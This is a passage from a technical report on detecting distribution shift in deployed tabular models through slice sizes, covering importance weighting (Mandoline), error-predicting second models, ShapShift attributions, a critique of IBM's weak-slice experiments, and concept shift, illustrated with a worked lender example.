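Adding up size times error rate across slices gives the overall error rate only if the slices form a partition. Suppose another lender monitors two overlapping slices, "low income" and "no credit history", and its model has an especially high error rate on people in both.

| Applicants | Error rate | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and no credit history | 90% | 80 | 20 |
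| Low income only | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| No credit history only | 20% | 20 | 100 |
| Neither | 5% | 880 | 780 |
| All | | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Before the change, the model made 124 mistakes, of which 76 were in the low-income slice and 76 in the slice with no credit history. These two counts add up to 152 rather than 124 because the sum counts the 72 mistakes on people in both slices twice and leaves out the 44 on people in neither.

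After the change, each slice has grown from 100 people to 120, but the number of mistakes has fallen from 124 to 97. This is because far fewer people now belong to both slices, and the model usually got those people wrong. With 10,000 baseline records and 2,000 new ones, the growth of both slices would be statistically significant. A one-sided test would therefore signal a likely rise in the error rate, even though the rate had fallen by more than a fifth.

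Ackerman and colleagues describe this possibility in the weak-slice paper but believe it is unlikely when there are many slices. They also point out that calculating all the overlaps would take far more computation. Their argument is plausible, but the same few recordings could enlarge hundreds of overlapping slices, like those FreaAI found in the frog data.

The lender can solve the problem by treating the four rows of the table as a partition. The sum is then correct and gives an error rate of 9.7% after the change. This works for two slices but not for 187, because there are up to 2¹⁸⁷ combinations of memberships. Almost all would be empty, and most of the rest would contain too few people to measure an error rate.

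### Reweighting the baseline data

Pollsters have a similar problem when their respondents do not resemble the voters. If young people are 10% of respondents but 20% of voters, a pollster can count each young respondent twice. Statisticians call this importance weighting. A baseline record's weight is the frequency of that kind of record in deployment divided by its frequency in the baseline data.

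For the lender with more low earners, the weights are 60/70 ≈ 0.86 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The 350, 200 and 400 baseline mistakes become 300, 200 and 800. The total is 1,300 out of 10,000, the same 13% as before, because reweighting a partition is another way to calculate the size part.

Weighting on all the features instead of on slices works poorly when there are many features. A few baseline records can get enormous weights, and new kinds of input have no baseline records to represent them. Irrelevant features make these problems worse. If the lender has replaced its application form and records the version number, no old application matches any new one, even though the version has nothing to do with the model's mistakes.

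Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, therefore calculate weights from slice membership alone. Their method works as follows:

1. The operator writes rules for the slices. These can overlap, and a rule can abstain on some records.
2. The program divides the labelled baseline data into two halves.
3. Using one half and the unlabelled deployment data, it fits a formula for the weights (described below).
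4. If the operator thinks a rule is sometimes wrong, it can supply an estimate of how often, and the program allows for this.
5. The program applies the weights to the other half and calculates the weighted error rate, which is its estimate of the error rate in deployment.

The weight of a record is proportional to

exp(δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δ₁₂g₁g₂ + …),

where *g*₁ is 1 if the record is in slice 1 and −1 if it is not, and likewise for the other slices. A product such as g₁g₂ appears only if the operator has marked the two slices as related. The program chooses the δ values so that every slice in the weighted baseline data is as large as in deployment, and every related pair overlaps as often.

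Leaving out the products can make the estimate wrong. In the example with low income and no credit history, a formula without a product matches the new size of each slice but not the smaller overlap, so it estimates an error rate of 14.0%. Adding the product gives the correct 9.7%. Mandoline allows each slice to be related to at most one other, which suits a handful of handwritten rules better than FreaAI's long lists of overlapping slices.

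The estimate is valid only if there has been no concept shift. Each combination of memberships found in deployment must also occur in the baseline data, or there are no matching baseline examples to reweight. The slices must also capture every shift that affects the error rate. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimate's error. One term in the bound accounts for relevant shifts the slices miss, and more data does not reduce that term.

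Their limit also includes a sampling error that grows with the largest weight. Suppose a slice grows from 0.5% to 5% of applicants, so that each of its members has a weight of about 10. Of the 10,000 baseline applicants, 50 are in the slice, but the program uses only half of the baseline to estimate the error rate. In that estimate, about 25 people must represent 5% of the new applicants.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on images and text. The next table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

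| Task | Change | No adjustment | Best weighting on features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying faces as male or female | Blurry photos rise from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Finding toxic comments | Different mix of identity groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | One genre of text to several | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The photographs are an easy case because the researchers created the shift by adding blurry photos, and "blurry" was the only slice. The model was 97.5% accurate on sharp photos and 91% on blurry ones, so one could calculate from the share of blurry photos that its accuracy would fall to about 95.6%. For the comments, simple keyword rules such as "contains *man*, *men* or *male*" worked about as well as the dataset's own labels for identity groups.

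The sentence task is more realistic, since nobody knew exactly what had changed. Its slices used the model's own output, with three recording which answer it gave and six recording how uncertain it was. Across eight models, Mandoline's largest error was 5.9 points, compared with 14.6 for the best alternative. Mandoline's average error of 3.6 points is still large for a lender whose error rate is 9.5%.

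In a harder test, the accuracy of Mandoline's estimate depended heavily on the slices. The new sentence pairs contained many more cases where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. With a single slice, for reused words, the estimate was wrong by 16.9 points. Adding rules for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding a slice from a classifier trained to separate old data from new reduced it to 0.6. The researchers used labels to measure these errors, so an operator without labels would have no direct way to tell whether its own estimate was wrong by 16.9 points or 0.6.

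Importance weighting can also make estimates less accurate when the change comes from a software fault. Leest and colleagues estimated the F1-score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. The F1-score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. When customers really became less active, importance weighting estimated the score to within 0.01 on average, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. They then simulated a fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of customers. The error was 0.16 with importance weighting and only 0.09 when assuming no change.

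The weighting failed because customers with zero activity in the baseline data were truly inactive and likely to leave, while many of those affected by the fault were still listening to music. The fault therefore amounts to a concept shift, since the same recorded features no longer imply the same chance of leaving. Leest and colleagues tested weighting on the features, not Mandoline, but Mandoline's weighting by slices also assumes that the link between what is recorded and the outcome stays the same. An operator should rule out a fault in the data before trusting either estimate.

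### A slice made of the model's mistakes

If a slice contained exactly the inputs that the model gets wrong, its size would equal the error rate. The lender's slice C is far from this, because the model's error rate is 40% in C and 6.1% outside it. Each extra percentage point in C's size therefore adds only about a third of a point to the overall error rate, if the mix of other applicants stays the same. A slice's size tracks the overall error rate more directly as the model's error rate gets closer to 100% inside the slice and zero outside it.

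Nobody can write a rule that picks out exactly the set of inputs a model gets wrong without knowing the correct answers. Amoukou and colleagues approximate that set with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. This may be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input on which the first tends to make large errors.

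Because the predicted errors can be quite inaccurate, they use labelled baseline data to choose two cut-offs, one for a large true error and one for a large predicted error. The program flags every input whose predicted error is above the second cut-off. To choose the cut-offs, it tries a grid of pairs, discards those for which more than 20% of the flagged inputs have small true errors, and keeps the pair that catches the largest share of the large errors.

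The flagged inputs form a slice, although its rule is a model that people may not be able to read. In deployment, the program tracks this slice's size. It calculates a lower bound on the share of inputs with large errors since deployment began:

(share flagged so far) − (share of baseline records wrongly flagged) − (margins for sampling error).

The share of inputs with large errors is at least the flagged share minus the wrongly flagged share, because that difference is the share of inputs that are flagged and do have large errors. Nobody can observe the wrongly flagged share in deployment, so the researchers assume that on average it is no higher than in the baseline data. The program raises an alarm when the resulting lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of inputs with large errors in the baseline data, plus any increase the operator will tolerate.

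Suppose 10% of the lender's baseline applicants had large errors. The program correctly flagged 8% of all applicants and wrongly flagged another 2%. Later the flagged share rises from 10% to 15%. Subtracting the 2% wrongly flagged gives an estimate, before margins, that 13% of applicants now have large errors. One version of the test compares this with the 10% of baseline applicants who had large errors, a gap of 3 points. A more sensitive version compares it with the 8% who had large errors and were flagged, a gap of 5 points. If the margins add up to 4 points, only the more sensitive version raises an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues used that version for their main results.

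As with the e-processes described earlier, the operator can check after every record. If the assumption about wrongly flagged inputs holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset limit. But this assumption rules out the problem that makes slice sizes ambiguous. If the 5 extra points of flagged applicants were all people the model handles well, the slice would grow but the number of large errors would not. In the researchers' experiments, the assumption held about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often less than one percentage point, though it could be larger on other datasets.

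The second models predicted errors poorly. In one set of tests, they explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the flagged inputs still included 40% to 90% of the large errors. On the 7,273 artificial shifts, tracking the flagged share detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable because the two methods define harm differently. The actual share of large errors rose in 2,971 shifts, but the actual average error rose in only 1,218.

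Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on 2014 census data from each US state to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. Tracking the flagged share detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average detected only 1%. The researchers counted any rise in the error rate as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. Even so, a lender could not assume that its model was still working well just because there had been no alarm.

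Detection also slows down as a deployment gets older, because the test uses the average since deployment. In the census experiment, the shift began at record 3,300, and successful detections came at record 3,727 on average. A flagged share that jumped from 10% to 15% at record 3,300 would average only 10.6% by record 3,727. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average since deployment.

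Other methods detect more harmful shifts but raise many more false alarms. Detectron trains a new classifier to agree with the original model on old data and disagree on new data, and raises an alarm when disagreeing is easy. Amoukou and colleagues compared it with their own method on health survey data. With 2,000 new records, Detectron detected 96% of harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 40%, and 2% of its alarms were false. With 8,593 records, their method detected 74%, while Detectron detected 98% and still had 60% false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) finds that some methods that estimate error from unlabelled data also react to harmless shifts, because they assume that the error must be higher than it was in training.

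### Changes in the average prediction

An operator always knows the model's predictions, even without labels. If the lender's approval rate falls, slice sizes can help explain why. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of the data.

Suppose the loan model approves 90% of applicants in A, 60% in B and 20% in C. The overall approval rate is 77% in the baseline data. When the share of low earners grows and the slice sizes become 60%, 20% and 20%, the overall rate falls to 70%.

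ShapShift uses a decision tree to describe the slices. The lender's tree might first ask whether an applicant earns below $30,000, and then ask everyone else whether they earn below $60,000. Two proportions describe how applicants move through it:

- The share who earn below $30,000 rises from 10% to 20%.
- Among the others, the share who earn below $60,000 rises from 22.2% to 25%.

The method changes one proportion at a time from its old value to its new one and recalculates the approval rate. The effect of each change depends on the order of the changes, so the method averages each effect over every possible order. This average is called a Shapley value. Here, the rise in low earners accounts for 6.3 of the 7 points, and the change among the others accounts for 0.7.

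Bewley and colleagues use proportions within groups because a single slice's overall size can't change on its own. If C grows, other slices must shrink, and they can do so in endless ways. A proportion within a group can change while all the others stay fixed. The result still depends on the tree. If the lender's tree first separated people who earn above $60,000, 4.7 points of the same fall would be attributed to the smaller share of high earners and 2.3 to the larger share of low earners among the rest.

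When the model is a single decision tree, these proportions explain the whole change. For other models, ShapShift builds or selects a tree that approximates how the predictions changed. The average prediction within a slice can then change too, because the mix of people in it changes. ShapShift labels this effect "unexplained", and it is similar to the within-slice part of a change in error. On 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained share averaged less than 6% for each kind of model tested. An unsuitable tree can make it much larger. For a neural network that predicts diabetes, the share was 73% with a standard way of building the tree and 8.1% with one designed for the purpose.

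None of this shows whether the predictions are right. The approval rate falls from 77% to 70% when low earners increase, and also when middle earners increase and the sizes become 40%, 55% and 5%. The error rate rises to 13% in the first case but stays at 9.5% in the second, so a lender that looked only at approvals could not tell the two apart.

The error rate can also change while the average prediction stays the same. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 1,000 borrowers will default. In one year, 260 of those 300 default, along with 40 of the others, so the model makes 80 mistakes. The next year, it again predicts 300 defaults, but only 200 of those borrowers default, along with 100 of the others. Predicted and actual defaults both still total 300, but the model now makes 200 mistakes.

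Bewley and colleagues note that their method can explain a change in the average of any number calculated from the inputs. An operator could therefore apply it to the errors predicted by a second model, like that of Amoukou and colleagues, to find which groups of applicants raised their average. The explanation would be only as reliable as the predicted errors.

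## What the weak-slice experiments showed

The main evidence that slice sizes can reveal a change in the data or a rise in the error rate comes from two experiments by Ackerman and colleagues at IBM. They presented the experiments in June 2021 at DeepTest, a workshop held alongside a software engineering conference. In the permutation experiment, they scrambled some of the features in the new data. In the error-rate experiment, they increased the share of records that the model gets wrong.

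### The datasets and their slices

The researchers used two public datasets, Adult (census records) and Anuran (frog calls), and a private collection of mammograms from a medical provider. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, for the census and frog data. For the mammograms, they used a neural network that predicted whether each image showed a tumour.

| | Census | Frogs | Mammograms |
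|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 14,653 | 2,159 | 568 |
| Features available for slices | 13 | 22 | 130 |
| Wrong predictions | 2,178 | 41 | 236 |
| Error rate | 14.9% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| Records searched for slices | 7,326 | 1,079 | 284 |
| Weak slices found | 187 | 771 | 29 |
| Slices that use one feature | 9.6% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Errors inside at least one slice | 94.3% | 92.7% | 94.7% |

Ackerman and colleagues randomly split each dataset in half 50 times, using one half as baseline data and the other as deployment data. FreaAI searched each baseline half for weak slices. The last four rows of the table describe these searches, with the slice figures averaged over the 50 splits. For the census and frog data, FreaAI also tried combinations of three features, but none passed its significance filter, so every slice uses one or two features.

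The researchers divided the wrong predictions equally, so each pair of halves had the same error rate. Error rates in real data would vary more. Without this rule, splitting the frog recordings could easily have put 17 of the 41 errors in one half and 24 in the other.

The features available for the mammogram slices included the size and location of any lumps. Someone has to examine the patient or the image to record these features, so a hospital could not count the mammograms in slices based on them as soon as the images arrived.

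### Scrambling the features

The permutation experiment asked whether slice sizes reveal a change in how features relate to each other. It had four steps:

1. Pick five of the 50 splits.
2. From each deployment half, draw a new dataset of the same size, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. Do this five times per split, for 25 datasets in total.
3. Choose 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the columns and the same range of percentages for the rows. Shuffle the values in those columns among those rows.
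4. Compare the slice sizes with the baseline half, using two-sided tests and Holm's correction, and count a detection if any slice has changed significantly.

The researchers shuffled the values in three ways, which they numbered E1 to E3.

| Scheme | Rows shuffled | New order of values | Links among the shuffled columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shuffle (E1) | The same in every column | Different for each column | Broken in those rows |
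| Joint shuffle (E2) | The same in every column | The same for every column | Kept |
| Scattered shuffle (E3) | Chosen afresh for each column | Different for each column | Broken in more rows |

All three also break the links between shuffled columns and the columns left alone.

The loan applicants from the start of the report show how much each scheme can change a slice's size. Of those applicants, 10% earned below $30,000, 20% were under 25, and 8% were both. If income and age were unrelated, only 10% × 20% = 2% would be both. Suppose someone shuffles half of the rows in both columns. The separate shuffle breaks the link for half of the applicants, so the slice of young low earners shrinks from 8% to 5%, halfway to 2%. Under the scattered shuffle, an applicant keeps the original pair of values only if neither column's selection included that row, which happens a quarter of the time. The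 slice therefore shrinks to 3.5%, three quarters of the way to 2%. The joint shuffle moves each income together with its age, so the slice stays at 8%.

Shuffling a share *r* of the rows in each of the slice's two columns moves the slice's size a fraction of the way to its "unrelated" size. That fraction is *r* under the separate shuffle, 2*r* − *r*² under the scattered shuffle and 0 under the joint shuffle. If only one of the two columns is shuffled, the fraction is *r* under all three shuffles.

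The census results fit this arithmetic. The test detected shuffling more often as Ackerman and colleagues shuffled more rows and columns, and it detected the scattered shuffle most often once they shuffled at least a quarter of the columns. When the shuffle includes every row, the scattered and separate shuffles are the same procedure, so any gap between them must be due to chance, although Ackerman and colleagues describe the scattered shuffle's advantage as holding for any share of rows.

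The joint shuffle also does not get steadily stronger as it takes in more columns. Moving ten of the 13 census columns together has the same effect on slice sizes as moving the other three, because both break only the links between the two groups. Moving all 13 only reorders the records, so the researchers were right to leave that case out.

On the mammograms, the test detected the scattered shuffle less often than on the census records, and the amount of shuffling made less difference. The gaps between the three schemes were also smaller. The frog results were similar.

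These detection rates are rough. With 25 comparisons and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 25 datasets came from only five splits and shared five sets of slices.

### Alarms without any shuffling

When Ackerman and colleagues shuffled nothing, the test also raised alarms too often at every significance level they tried (more than 5% of the time at the 5% level, for example). They attribute this to drawing the records with replacement, which duplicates some and drops others and so changes the data slightly.

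Statisticians know this problem from the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from one sample. Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix (2014), in *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples*, explain that such data contain two rounds of sampling error, because the original sample differs by chance from the population and the redrawn sample differs by chance from the original. An ordinary test allows for only one round. In a one-sample z-test, the second round doubles the variance of *z*, so a two-sided test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 17%.

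The effect was smaller at IBM because the researchers redrew only one of the two halves. The difference between two slice sizes normally contains an equal amount of sampling error from each half. Redrawing the deployment half adds a third equal amount, so the variance of *z* is 1.5 times what the test assumes. For one slice tested at the 5% level, the false-alarm rate rises to about 11%.

Correcting for many slices makes the excess worse, because it pushes the test into the far tail of the bell curve, where a little extra spread matters most. With 187 slices, Holm's first threshold is about 0.00027, but an unchanged slice's p-value would fall below it with probability about 0.0029, roughly eleven times the intended rate. If the slices were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 42% instead of 5%. The census slices overlap heavily, so the actual chance was probably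 well below 42%, but false alarms could still account for many of the detections at the mildest settings.

The detection rates for shuffled data are therefore best compared with the rate for unshuffled data, since both include the same redrawing. The census result holds up in that comparison, because detection rose as the shuffling increased.

The IBM team could have used a cleaner design. Janitza and colleagues recommend drawing without replacement, and the team already had 50 different splits, so it could have shuffled 25 of the deployment halves directly, once each. The comparison with no shuffling would then have measured the method's real false-alarm rate, which the paper does not report. Ackerman and colleagues expect this rate to match the nominal level. It could be lower, because Holm's correction is strict when slices overlap, or higher, because they measured the baseline sizes in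 the same records that FreaAI had searched.

### Slices that shuffling cannot move

Shuffling a column does not change which values it contains. If 10% of applicants earn below $30,000 before the shuffle, 10% still do afterwards, whichever scheme the researchers use. Therefore, only redrawing records can change the size of a slice that uses one feature.

This strengthens the result for the census records. About 18 of the 187 slices use one feature, so the increase in detections must come from the other 169 or so. Weak slices on two features can therefore reveal a multivariate change that leaves the distribution of each individual feature unchanged, at least when the change is large and there are 7,000 records on each side.

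The mammogram result is much harder to interpret. On the full data, all 29 slices used one feature. For the permutation experiment, Ackerman and colleagues first removed 61 of the 130 features, mostly yes/no features with nearly the same answer for every patient, because shuffling those often changed nothing. They searched for slices again but don't report how many of the new slices used two features. If none did, shuffling had no effect on the test, and every detection on the mammograms came from the redrawing. The low and fairly flat detection rates are consistent with this possibility. The small differences between the schemes suggest that a few slices may have used two features, but those differences could also be due to chance.

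On the frog data, the test had only about 1,080 records in each half and had to correct for 771 slices, which may be enough to explain its weak performance. One-feature slices cannot explain it, because 94% of the frog slices used two features.

The experiment also could not show whether the changes it detected made the model any worse. The stated goal was to detect changes in the data that are likely to affect the model, but shuffling creates records whose correct answer nobody knows, such as the paper's example of a ten-year-old with twelve years of education. The researchers correctly reply that these odd combinations do not affect their test, which uses only features, but checking the model's performance would require the correct answers. They also did not run a rival method, such as a partition or maximum mean discrepancy, on the same data, so the experiment does not show that weak slices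 are a better choice than other two-feature slices.

### Adding wrong predictions

The error-rate experiment addressed the model's performance directly. The researchers resampled each deployment half with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, taking more of the records the model had misclassified and fewer of those it had classified correctly. They then used one-sided tests to check whether any weak slice had grown.

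They controlled the increase through the odds of an error, meaning the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of correct ones. They multiplied these odds by *k*, which ranged from 1 to 10. If the old error rate is *e*, the new one is

e′ = ke / (1 − e + ke).

Multiplying the error rate itself would not have worked for the mammograms, because even 2.5 times 41.5% is more than 100%. The next table shows the error rates that some of the multipliers produce.

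| Multiplier | Census | Frogs | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 1.9% | 41.5% |
| 1.5 | 20.8% | 2.8% | 51.6% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 3.7% | 58.7% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 5.5% | 68.1% |
| 5 | 46.6% | 8.8% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 16.2% | 87.7% |

The researchers ran each multiplier once on all 50 splits. Detection increased with the multiplier, but the frog data needed a much larger one than the other two datasets. Ackerman and colleagues think the frog data's low initial error rate is the likely reason. Tripling the odds adds almost 20 percentage points to the census error rate but less than 4 to the frog error rate.

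A perfect slice would contain all the model's errors and nothing else. With a multiplier of 2, it would grow from 20 frog recordings to about 39. The one-sided p-value would be roughly 0.009, far above the first threshold of 0.000065 for 771 slices, so even a perfect slice would usually fail to reveal a near doubling of the error rate. In the census data, a perfect slice would grow from 1,089 people to about 1,310 with a multiplier of only 1.25, and that would easily pass the threshold for 187 slices. Detection was harder in the frog data because it combined few errors, few records and a very long list of slices.

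Large multipliers also meant copying the same records many times. With a multiplier of 10, the new frog dataset contains about 171 wrong predictions, all drawn from about 20 recordings, so each recording appears eight or nine times on average. In deployment, 171 errors would come from 171 different calls, and some would probably fall outside the old slices. The researchers acknowledge that duplication is unrealistic and suggest generating new synthetic records instead.

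### Why the weak slices had to grow

The design of the error-rate experiment made growth in the weak slices almost certain. Let *q* be the share of all wrong predictions that fall in a slice, and *g* the share of all correct predictions that do. When the researchers raise the error rate from *e* to *e*′ by redrawing, the slice's expected growth is

(e′ − e) · (q − g).

A weak slice has an above-average error rate, meaning that *q* is larger than *g*. Both terms are then positive, so the slice must grow on average, unless it looked weak in the baseline half only by luck. The experiment therefore measured how large the rise had to be, and how many records it took, before the test could detect growth that the design had built in.

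In the lender's baseline data, slice C contains 42.1% of the wrong predictions and 6.6% of the correct ones. Suppose the lender resamples its records until the overall error rate doubles.

| Slice | Size before | Size after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (above $60,000) | 70% | 66.5% | 5% | 10.5% |
| B ($30,000 to $60,000) | 20% | 20.1% | 10% | 19.9% |
| C (below $30,000) | 10% | 13.4% | 40% | 59.8% |
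| All | | | 9.5% | 19% |

Slice C grows by 3.4 points, which the lender could detect in a batch of 2,000 applicants. But if the lender multiplied the new slice sizes by the old error rates, it would estimate an overall error rate of 10.7%, when the true rate is 19%. Only 1.2 points of the 9.5-point rise in the error rate come from changes in slice size, and the rest come from higher error rates within the slices. So even in an experiment that favours the method, a significant result doesn't show how much the error rate has risen.

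The error rates within slices rise because the redrawing selects records by whether the model got them wrong. If a real lender attracted more low earners, there would be no particular reason for most of the newcomers to be people the model misjudges. A real lender's errors could also rise because of a kind of applicant who was rare in the baseline data, and the weak slices might not include such people.

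Neither experiment included concept shift. The researchers never made the model start failing on inputs it used to get right. The permutation experiment didn't use the labels, and the error-rate experiment changed only the number of copies of each record, not its features, correct answer or prediction.

The error-rate experiment also had no harmless shifts, meaning changes in the inputs that leave the error rate level or lower it. Ackerman and colleagues point out that an ordinary test on single features could also detect their redrawn data, but could not easily show whether the error rate had gone up or down. The one-sided slice test is supposed to add that information. To show that it does, they would have needed to include harmless shifts and count how often the test raised no alarm. Without those, a detector that raised an alarm at every change in the inputs could have done just as well.

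For the mammograms, the slice test is especially similar to single-feature tests. The error-rate experiment used the full data, where every slice was a range or category of one feature, so charts of individual features could in principle have shown a hospital whatever the test detected.

### Replication and later work

Ackerman and colleagues did not release their code, which was part of a product under development, or their data, which included the private mammograms. The census and frog datasets are public, and IBM has described how FreaAI works, so another team could write its own version and repeat most of the study. No independent replication appears to have been published.

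A few months later, the same group tested a different detector on the scattered shuffle. In *Detecting model drift using polynomial relations*, Roffe, Ackerman and colleagues (2021) looked for formulas that predict one numeric feature from two others in Australian weather records, London bicycle hire data and personal loan data, then checked whether the formulas still fitted after the shuffle. As the shuffling increased, formulas that had fitted well at first quickly lost their fit, while the fit of weak ones hardly changed. This is further evidence that monitoring links between features can reveal a shuffle, but the study did not test slice sizes. It also included no predictive model, so it did not test whether a significant change in the data can harm one, which Roffe and colleagues call "highly intuitive".

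In their 2022 textbook, Ackerman and colleagues describe the weak-slice method again without new experiments. They add that changes in slice size indicate likely changes in accuracy "assuming stability of the slice rules", meaning that the slices have to stay weak. An operator without labels cannot confirm that they have.

IBM next used the slices to contain errors instead of detecting change. In *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023) select a small set of records to send to a human reviewer, typically no more than 10% of the data. They note that FreaAI can return several thousand slices, which together often cover a high proportion of the records. Their most successful strategy adds slices one at a time, choosing those that best cover records not yet in the set. An operator could monitor the size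 of such a set as a single slice, though the 2023 paper does not test this. One test would then replace hundreds of overlapping ones, and the frog data would not have needed a threshold of 0.000065.

Later comparisons of drift detectors have mostly addressed other questions. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) built artificial loan data in which the correct answer changes for only one subgroup. They tested four detectors that require labels, and all four became unreliable when the subgroup made up less than about a tenth of the data. Monitoring slice sizes could not have detected this change, because the distribution of the applicants' features stays the same.

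## Harmful shifts that slice sizes miss

A model's error rate can rise sharply while every slice that the operator counts stays the same size. The change may be in a combination of more features than any slice uses, in which case finer slices help. Or a slice may grow but be too small for the change to be statistically significant, in which case more records help. Concept shift is worse, because no method that uses inputs alone can detect it.

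### Concept shift

Suppose rents rise steeply, and the lender's model starts to misjudge people on good incomes. Its error rate in slice A goes from 5% to 15%, while the same kinds of people apply as before. The overall error rate is now

0.70 × 15% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.10 × 40% = 10.5% + 2% + 4% = 16.5%.

That is 700 more wrong predictions per 10,000 applicants than at the old rate of 9.5%. The slices still hold 70%, 20% and 10% of applicants, so any estimate, including Mandoline's, that combines their sizes with the old error rates is still 9.5%.

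If p(x) has not changed, better slices would not help a monitor that uses only inputs. The monitor decides whether to raise an alarm from a batch of inputs, and every possible batch is as likely as it was before, so the chance of an alarm is also the same. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm in 5% of batches whether the model's error rate is 9.5% or 16.5%, however large the batches are. The same is true of monitors that use the model's predictions, its confidence or the errors predicted by a second model, because software calculates all of these from the inputs.

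*When to Trust a PFN* therefore excludes concept shift from the scope of its proposed label-free monitor. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems with a similar conclusion about predicting a model's decline from unlabelled data.

Often p(x) changes at the same time as p(y given x), and the change in p(x) alters slice sizes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than another but causes the same symptoms at both. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and a cough is present in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Coughing patients then make up 8% + 9% = 17% of the total, and 47% of them have the disease. At a hospital where the disease is twice as common, coughing patients make up 24% of the total, and 67% of them have it. The larger slice is a useful warning, but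 it does not show that coughing patients are now more likely to have the disease.

According to the same paper, such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. They can also make an error rate estimated from slice sizes move in the opposite direction from the true rate. Suppose the lender's share of low earners halves to 5%, slice A grows to 75%, and the error rate in A doubles to 10%. Combining the new sizes with the old error rates suggests that the overall rate has fallen from 9.5% to 7.75%, but the true rate has risen to 11.5%.

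Once outcomes arrive, a lender can look for concept shift by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit models that have become worse at separating defaulters from other borrowers. The lender tests whether a different mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model itself, which is consistent with concept shift. But the rest could have other causes, since Leest and colleagues showed with their simulated fault that a broken data pipeline can look just like concept shift.

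### Concept shift in a small subgroup

Even detectors that use labels can miss concept shift that affects only a small subgroup. Giobergia and colleagues built a benchmark, the Subgroup Agrawal Drift Dataset, to measure this. It uses an older program that generates artificial loan applicants with nine features, including salary, age, education and zip code, and offers ten formulas for whether the loan is approved. The researchers choose a random subgroup of a given size and gradually switch its members from one formula to another, while everyone else keeps the old one. One subgroup, about 5% of applicants, consisted of people aged 29 to 77 who had one of three levels of education and lived in one zip code.

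In the paper's main illustration, the model's accuracy falls to zero on a subgroup containing 2% of the data, while overall accuracy falls by only about two points. If the loan model's error rate rose from 5% to 100% on a subgroup making up 2% of applicants, all in slice A, its overall error rate would rise by 1.9 points, to 11.4%. In a batch of 1,000 labelled applicants, errors would rise from about 95 to 114, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 9. Among the 20 applicants in the subgroup, errors would rise from 1 to 20.

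Giobergia and colleagues trained a small decision tree on 10,000 applicants, then ran it on 200 batches of 1,000, with the switch centred on the 100th. They tested four standard detectors, all of which received the correct answer for every applicant. DDM tracks the error rate, EDDM tracks the distance between errors, and HDDM and FHDDM compare recent results with older ones using a mathematical limit on chance variation. All four became unreliable on subgroups smaller than about a tenth of the data, though DDM worked on smaller ones than EDDM did. The detectors missed shifts, but their rate of false alarms hardly changed.

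The researchers tuned each detector on the benchmark, so an operator should not expect better results. But they also counted every change of formula as a shift. Two formulas may agree about most people in a small subgroup, so some of the missed shifts may have done little harm.

The detectors' main problem was pooling everyone's errors. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of automated grading of language models' answers, compared a pooled check with separate checks on each group, using the same labelling budget. In one setting, the pooled check missed a severe local shift in 68% of runs, while the separate checks missed it in 12%. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) also reports that separate detectors did better, but only when the groups were meaningful clusters rather than random divisions of the data.

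### How common concept shift is

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a collection of real shifts from five tabular datasets. In 169 cases, a model lost significant accuracy when it moved from one population to another. The researchers divided each loss between input shift and concept shift, and concept shift was the main cause in 80% of cases. Even a perfect estimate based on inputs would have missed most of the loss in those cases.

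The 80% figure does not apply directly to a lender that monitors its own model, because cases such as California and Puerto Rico compare two places, while the lender wants to compare two periods. The figure also covers only large losses, so it does not show how often concept shift occurs in general.

Later studies also find concept shift in tabular data, but they do not measure how common it is over time. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 moves between places, explains that tables are more prone to it than images because they often leave out variables that affect the outcome, whereas people label a given kind of image consistently. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that two strong tabular models, TabPFN v2 and XGBoost, were less accurate on datasets with concept shift than on datasets with input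 shift. However, these were different datasets, and some may have been harder to begin with.

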